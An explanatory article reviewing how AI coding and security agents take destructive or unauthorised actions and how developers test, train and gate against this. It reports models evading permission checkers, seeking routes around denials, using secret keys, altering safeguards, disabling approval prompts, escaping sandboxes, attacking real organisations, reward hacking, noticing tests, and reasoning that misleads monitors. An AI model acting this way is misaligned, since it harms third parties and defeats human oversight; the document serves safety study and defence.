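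Blocking unsafe actions does not ensure a good result either. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench, the earlier version of the benchmark, in which a system blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The review calls this effect the "verifier tax" and warns that the evidence for it comes from a single study. The gains in the table above suggest the tax is not inevitable.

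Simple arithmetic shows how retries can wear down a check that sometimes misses. If each unsafe attempt has an independent 6 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is:

**1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.46**

A gate that always refuses a given call does not depend on this kind of luck, but an agent can still look for a different call that does the same damage. Checking the effect instead of the command, as Bainbridge recommended, blocks more of these alternatives.

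Finally, a series of permitted steps can lead to a result that the company would have refused. Suppose an airline forbids changes to its cheapest tickets but lets any customer pay for an upgrade and later downgrade for a refund. An agent could upgrade a ticket, change the flight and then downgrade it again. Each call follows the rules, so a gate that checks only the current record would allow it. Rules about sequences, like those in LeanGuard and Soteria, could forbid this one, but only after someone at the airline has thought of it.

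## Training coding agents to avoid destructive actions

A gate enforces only the rules someone thought to write. Developers can also train the model to propose fewer destructive actions, even in situations no rule covers. OpenAI and Anthropic reported large improvements on their own tests in 2026. That same year, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises, and that its pre-release testing had not predicted these break-ins.

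### What only the model can see

Suppose a user mentions drafting some notes, then an hour later asks an agent to "clean the folder" that holds the only copy. A gate would allow the deletion because the command and the location are both permitted. Claude Code's permission checker receives the user's messages, but normally not the list of files. Only the model running the agent has both, so only it could recognize that the command would delete the notes.

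OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, gives "clean the folder" as an example of a simple instruction that can hide a dangerous operation. No list of rules can cover every such case, because the user usually does want the folder emptied.

Training also has practical advantages. An action the model never proposes cannot get past a checker or start a series of retries, and training still works when somebody has misconfigured a gate or turned off the approval prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's own alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend, as the main way to avoid this kind of harm in a large public release, and states that "there is no substitute for this". That claim is fair for decisions that need the whole context but too strong for deletions, since a soft delete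 would save the notes whatever the model did.

### Rewarding an agent for leaving edits alone

OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the task. An agent can get back to a familiar state by reverting the changed files, but this erases the user's work.

OpenAI addressed this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many practice tasks and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. It worked roughly like this:

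1. The agent starts a coding task in a practice project.
2. A simulated user makes edits that conflict with the agent's work.
3. The agent has to finish the task in files that no longer match what it wrote.
4. If it has not reverted the user's changes by the end, it receives a reward.
5. Training adjusts the model's weights towards the behaviour that earned the reward.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* had already described this method in November 2025. For GPT-5.3-Codex, released the following February, OpenAI also added instructions to the Codex command-line program so that the model would clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

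To measure the effect, OpenAI built a test of whether a model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions. The first four scores below come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), and the last comes from *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, by the blogger thezvi.

| Model | Destructive actions avoided |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 66% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 75% |
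| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 88% |

Training with a simulated user cannot fully explain the last jump in scores, because OpenAI had trained the two previous models the same way. The scores don't show whether the new instructions helped, OpenAI improved the training, or a more capable model handled the conflicts better.

The test also resembles the training. A model that has learned to leave a user's edits alone has not necessarily learned to stop when a login fails, which the PocketOS agent failed to do. The addendum reports no equivalent of a false-block rate, such as how often a trained model keeps files the user wanted deleted.

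Failures fell from 34 to 12 percent over the five models, a factor of about 2.8. If real errors fell as much, the fifty agents in the earlier calculation would cause about 3.5 harmful actions in ten minutes instead of 10. That improvement is useful, but far smaller than the factor of 500 needed to match one careful person.

thezvi pointed out that a handful of commands cause most of the serious trouble, and suggested making the model stop and reconsider before using any of them. This would be cheap, and it would give the model a pause in which it actually does something. But the same model would still make the decision, and it could reach the same wrong answer twice.

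In July 2026, users reported serious deletions by a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) describes one user who lost nearly every file on a Mac and another who lost a production database. In every reported case, the user had given the agent full access with no sandbox (an isolated environment that limits which files and networks an agent can reach). Reports on social media are an incomplete record, and people who turn off a sandbox may be doing riskier work. Still, Codex's default sandbox confines edits to the project folder, and such a sandbox would prevent an agent from wiping the rest of the computer, though it would not protect the project's own files.

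### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a broader set of tests. In one, the model worked in simulated email, messaging, sales and project-management software. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task could be completed safely. The table shows the share of runs with any harmful outcome, including deletions, unauthorized payments and leaked data. The confirmation policy consists of written instructions that tell the model when to ask the user before acting.

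| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Changing the model reduced harmful outcomes more than adding the policy did. If the two had worked independently, the rate with both would have been about 1.4 percent (8.0 × 3.4 ÷ 18.8). It was 3.0 percent, so they seem to have prevented many of the same errors. The policy alone cut Sol's rate of destructive actions from 2.9 percent to zero, and Astra took none with or without it. With the policy, Astra still made unauthorized transactions in 4.3 percent of cases.

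Other tests measured what the model does when something stands in its way:

| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permission checker has refused an action | Retrying it or evading the checker | 5% | 0% |
| The system shows a warning or denies access | Looking for another way to do the same thing | 64% | 19% |
| A security exercise is too hard to solve properly | Attacking a system outside the exercise | 55% | 0% |

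OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so the model could not have learned those specific tests. The second test is the closest to the PocketOS deletion. Astra did much better than Sol on it but still looked for a way around the barrier in nearly one in five runs. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the tests without the other safeguards that might have stopped the model.

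OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to Codex. It kept each conversation up to the final turn, had Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn, and used another model to simulate the tools. A monitor then looked for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's.

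Astra's rate is about one flag in every 1,600 tasks. At that rate, fifty agents each doing 20 tasks a day would produce about three flags a week. The number is only a rough guide, because the monitor can be wrong and each replay covered just the last turn of a session.

The flagged runs show which habits remained. In one run, Astra was asked to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. In another, it changed a safeguard that allowed only reviewed code to reach the live system. In a third, it set up an hourly agent, gave it more permissions than the job needed and turned off its approval prompts. Astra was flagged less often than Sol overall, but more often for searching for credentials. A company that uses Astra therefore has good reason to keep powerful keys where an agent cannot find them.

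### How much a score of zero proves

Astra's zeros do not mean that its failure rate is zero. A standard rule of thumb gives an upper limit, with 95 percent confidence, after a series of independent runs without a failure:

**highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of runs**

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. A developer would need about 1.5 million such runs to demonstrate the error probability of two in a million required by the earlier calculation. Those runs would also have to resemble the agent's real work. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that finding no failures in these tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

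The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found failures that OpenAI's own tests had missed. It gave Astra difficult security exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, although other AI models simulated everything the agent could reach. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Yang and colleagues found a similarly large effect when they stated the scope of ordinary operations tasks.

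Astra often asked for permission in AISI's test, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Asking the user works as a check only if something outside the model blocks the action until a person replies.

### What Anthropic's tests measure

Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, depend heavily on the test. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the model's system card, reports a failure rate of 0.8 percent in one evaluation, compared with 25 percent for the older Claude Opus 4.5. In another evaluation, models continued sessions that researchers had partly written in advance. Mythos Preview acted destructively in 18 to 25 percent of these cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 40 to 48 percent. In monitoring of actual use, fewer than 0.01 percent of Mythos Preview's outputs got around a restriction.

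These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The first two come from situations Anthropic designed to provoke bad behaviour, while most real requests give a model no reason to delete anything. The test with a prepared session is a useful warning about long tasks, because an agent that has already begun to misbehave may continue. None of the three figures measures how likely an agent is to delete a company's database in real use.

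### When the model suspects a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test, so researchers check whether it mentions one in the reasoning it writes before acting. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had mentioned this, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. Suspicions that the models wrote down therefore don't explain the improvement, though a model can recognise a test without writing so.

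Apollo Research tested Astra separately and found such remarks in 41 percent of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 51 percent at the maximum. It had only three days for testing. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

A model that suspects it is in a simulation may also be less careful, because its actions would have no real consequences. This is harmless in a simulation, but dangerous if the model is wrong.

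### Security exercises that reached real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organisations' systems. Each model was doing an exercise to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network. The models were told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual in such exercises, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic builds into its products.

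Anthropic first thought the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After a closer look, it identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to pursue the task even when this could cause harm. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. When researchers replayed its session with clearer signs that the environment was real, it mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

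Claude Opus 4.7 made what Reason would call a mistake. It correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had nearly the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic replayed parts of the session with different information added:

| Information added | Replays in which the model accessed or attacked the real company |
|---|---|
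| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The model needed a clear statement of what it was allowed to touch, which more proof that the company existed did not provide. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state the scope of every exercise and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the setup. Instructions still apply when a misconfigured network makes such claims false.

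Anthropic then recreated the exercise in a simulation and ran each model 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31 and 33 percent, always after correctly stating that the environment was fake. These rates probably overstate the danger, because an automated tester was trying to draw out bad behaviour.

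The problem also appeared outside security work. In simulated software and data-engineering tasks that the model could not finish within its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 percent of runs and Opus 5 in 15 percent. Mythos 5.1, the newest model, never did. But the older Claude Opus 4.8 had tried in only 35 percent of runs, so an upgrade can also make this behavior more frequent, and a company that relies on a model's restraint has to test each new model.

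In a separate incident, AISI was testing Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately turned on. The model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Although Anthropic trains Claude, it responded with a restriction outside the model, which took effect without first training a better one.

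### Reasoning that misleads a monitor

A model's biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic ran the recorded Mythos 5 session through a monitor designed to find sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. This was a common-cause failure, because the same false belief undermined both the model's restraint and the monitor.

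This supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's explanations from Claude Code's permission checker. In a test on the recorded sessions, that checker would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 percent of Opus 4.7's. But it would have blocked only 7 percent in the third incident Anthropic tested, possibly because the session looked like an ordinary exercise, which the checker's instructions allowed.

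### Bad habits from training

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns the reward, including behaviour the developer never intended. If a practice task has a loophole, or is impossible to solve honestly, the model can learn to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), flawed practice tasks contribute disproportionately to harmful behaviour.

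Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 practice environments that it knew allowed cheating. In a simulation based on an attack by another company's models, this version attacked an outside organisation in 38 percent of runs, while none of the eight Anthropic production models tested for comparison did. The experiment shows that learning to cheat can make a model more likely to cause harm elsewhere, but not that cheating caused the real incidents. Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5.

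Keeping such tasks out of training is difficult at this scale. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its practice environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems such as loopholes and broken tasks. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, much as clinicians dismiss drug alerts.

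### How copies can fail together

Copies of one model also share the bad habits they learned in training. In the Claude Opus 4.7 incident, Anthropic found that the four separate runs of the same exercise all mistook the same real company for the fictional target. Agreement between those runs would not have been evidence that they had the right target.

Agents that work together might also copy one another's bad habits. Suppose that each agent in a group of fifty has an independent 2 percent chance of cheating on its task, and that 40 percent of those who see another agent cheat do the same. The chance that at least one cheats without any prompting is:

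**1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64**

Without any influence, an average of one agent in the group of 50 would cheat. If the other 49 all see it cheat, about 20 of them will cheat too. Testing agents individually would detect the 2 percent who cheat on their own, but not those who cheat after seeing another agent do it.

These percentages are invented, and cheating on a task differs from deleting data. But the same mechanism could matter for deletions if one agent skips a backup, finishes sooner and leaves a record of its success where the other agents will read it.

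Better training may reduce this influence. OpenAI gave agents access to a simulated message board with posts that encouraged actions such as disclosing private information. Sol followed the instructions in 52 percent of runs and Astra in none. However, those posts were improper requests unrelated to the task, and an agent has better reason to copy a teammate whose work has been accepted. A company can also limit the spread by showing each agent only the results it needs from the others and setting a circuit breaker on the group's total deletions.
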